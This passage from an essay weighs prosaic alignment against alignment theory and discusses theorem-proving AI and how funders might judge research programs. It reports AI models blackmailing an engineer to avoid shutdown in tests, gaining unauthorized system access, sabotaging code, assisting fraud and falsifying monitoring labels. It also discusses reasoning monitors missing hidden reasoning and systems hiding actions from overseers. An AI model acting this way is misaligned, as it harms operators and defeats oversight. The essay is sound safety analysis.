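| **Prosaic alignment** | Teaching a model the reasons for good behavior improves its behavior in unfamiliar situations | Yes, in tests; newer models still misbehaved elsewhere | Progressive, with serious failures |

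Prosaic alignment has the strongest evidence in its favor and also the most evidence against it, because people can watch its products at work.

The favorable evidence includes experiments on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Earlier tests had put such models into fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

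The most efficient training examples were less like the test than the others were. In them, a person faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these examples worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself is tempted.

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning instead of just correct answers. If so, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow should help too, even though they look nothing like the test. Together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This is close to what Lakatos wanted, a new version of an idea that correctly predicts something further.

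The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they can't rule out that Claude would do something catastrophic in a situation they haven't tested.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents from that summer in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a setup error had connected them to the internet. The British government's AI Security Institute reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic partly blames poor security, but it also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had been using the new training methods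 in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so it had probably used them on Mythos 5.

Other companies' models have similar problems. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. A year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

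These failures support the theorists' distrust of tests but not their mathematics, because no theorem predicted which behavior would fail or when.

Some of the people best placed to explain such failures have lowered their ambitions. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work internally, but now concentrates more on research that could affect safety work within about 18 months. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025. This is sensible if the need is urgent, but it leaves fewer people besides the theorists looking for a complete explanation.

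### Is theorem-proving AI the missing tool?

Over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and settled a major question about the difficulty of algebraic computations. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that people still chose the problems, suggested the first strategies and had to make sense of the results. If alignment theory was short of people who could prove things, AI can now do much of that work.

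Singular learning theory has already benefited from a theorem by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka about shapes that have sharp points or cross themselves. Roughly, any such shape can be replaced with a smooth one that is easier to calculate with. The best settings of a neural network's weights often form such shapes, so researchers using the theory need Hironaka's theorem to work out how a network learns.

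In October 2026, Resolution announced that AI agents had written a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026), a researcher and the agents prepared a 112-page plan, and one agent then directed the others for about a week. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean for an estimated $135,000.

Mathematicians had known the theorem for decades, so this work by itself revealed nothing new about AI. But Resolution reports that it has already used the work to extend parts of singular learning theory. Clark argues that projects like this used to take so much time and money that very few people did them.

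AI has also done prosaic alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working on its own, had trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The company acknowledged that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

Making proofs easy to produce helps less if the hard part is choosing what to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove", needing only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. Much of the achievement in logical induction was likewise defining what it means to exploit a market.

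Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly in 1859, but nobody has yet stated a theorem whose proof would show that an AI system is safe. Requiring that the system never do anything its overseers object to isn't enough, because a system that hid its actions from them would meet that requirement.

A computer check can't catch this kind of mistake, because it only confirms that the proof establishes whatever statement is in the code. Mathematicians already face a milder version of this problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such checks, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), it counts 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture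 that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A mathematician can find such a gap by comparing the code with the paper, but a theorist checking a definition of safety has no such original to compare it with.

Faster proofs could still help theorists find better definitions by trial and error. A theorist who needs six months to work out what follows from a definition can try 20 in ten years, but one who needs only a week can try about 500. Cheap graphics processors helped neural network researchers in much the same way.

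A research program that is really waiting for a tool should improve as the tool does. Singular learning theory shows one early sign of this. Agent foundations doesn't yet, and a shortage of people to write proofs will be a less convincing excuse for that from now on.

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) is more optimistic. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Snider was impressed that Claude kept going, because it could have called the problem too hard and Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed. Snider concludes that an AI can be both clever enough to automate safety research and trustworthy enough to do it. A commenter replied that this is good news only if there is a robust form of alignment for the AI to find.

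The commenter's doubt is fair, and the example has another problem. Lean would have exposed a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no comparable tool would expose a false assurance that a new AI system is safe.

### Can theory arrive in time?

Vindication has often taken decades, and alignment theorists may not have that long. MIRI stopped sponsoring agent foundations for that reason. Snider, who is hopeful about alignment, also thinks little time is left before AI makes leaps in AI research.

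Theorem-proving AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a program needs ten more years to find the right concepts and another ten to prove things about them. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster, the program still needs just over ten years. If the proofs would have taken only four of the 20 years, it still needs about 16. AI may also get better at finding concepts, but the same systems can speed up AI capabilities research, which brings the deadline closer.

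Some theoretical work could be useful well before it is complete. A proof that a certain kind of guarantee is impossible, for example, could stop a company from relying on such a guarantee next year. Theory that takes longer to finish would become a better bet if governments or companies slowed AI development.

Prosaic alignment has an advantage under a deadline because it can test a new method in months. That advantage disappears if its methods stop working on much more capable systems, which is what the theorists fear most. Kutasov and colleagues have seen no sign of this so far, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will scale.

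### What a funder could ask for

A funder can't wait for vindication, but it can ask a program to name some signs of progress in advance, with dates, and have an outsider judge them. Several would suit alignment theory:

1. The theory predicts an odd behavior in a trained network before anyone has seen it. *AI as a science* suggests this, and also proposes writing by hand a small program that does something people could previously get only by training a network.
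2. The theorems come to need fewer special conditions. John Wentworth and David Lorell's result about shared concepts, for example, could be extended to observers who make different predictions.
3. A guarantee for one part of a system still holds when engineers connect that part to other models, tools and people. RESI plans to study this, and counts working demonstrations in real systems as progress.
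4. People outside alignment use a result for their own purposes, as physicists used the geometry of Penrose's tiles.
5. The theorists publish a list of statements for AI to prove or disprove, and explain what an engineer would do differently in each case.

The last of these is easy to request and would quickly show whether a group knows what it wants to prove. Use by outsiders is more convincing, but it may come too late to inform a funding decision.

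Prosaic alignment should have to meet similar standards. Before a company releases its next model, its researchers could predict which kinds of misbehavior will appear outside the laboratory and how often. Theorists could make their own predictions about the same model, and a funder could compare the two sets of predictions within a year.
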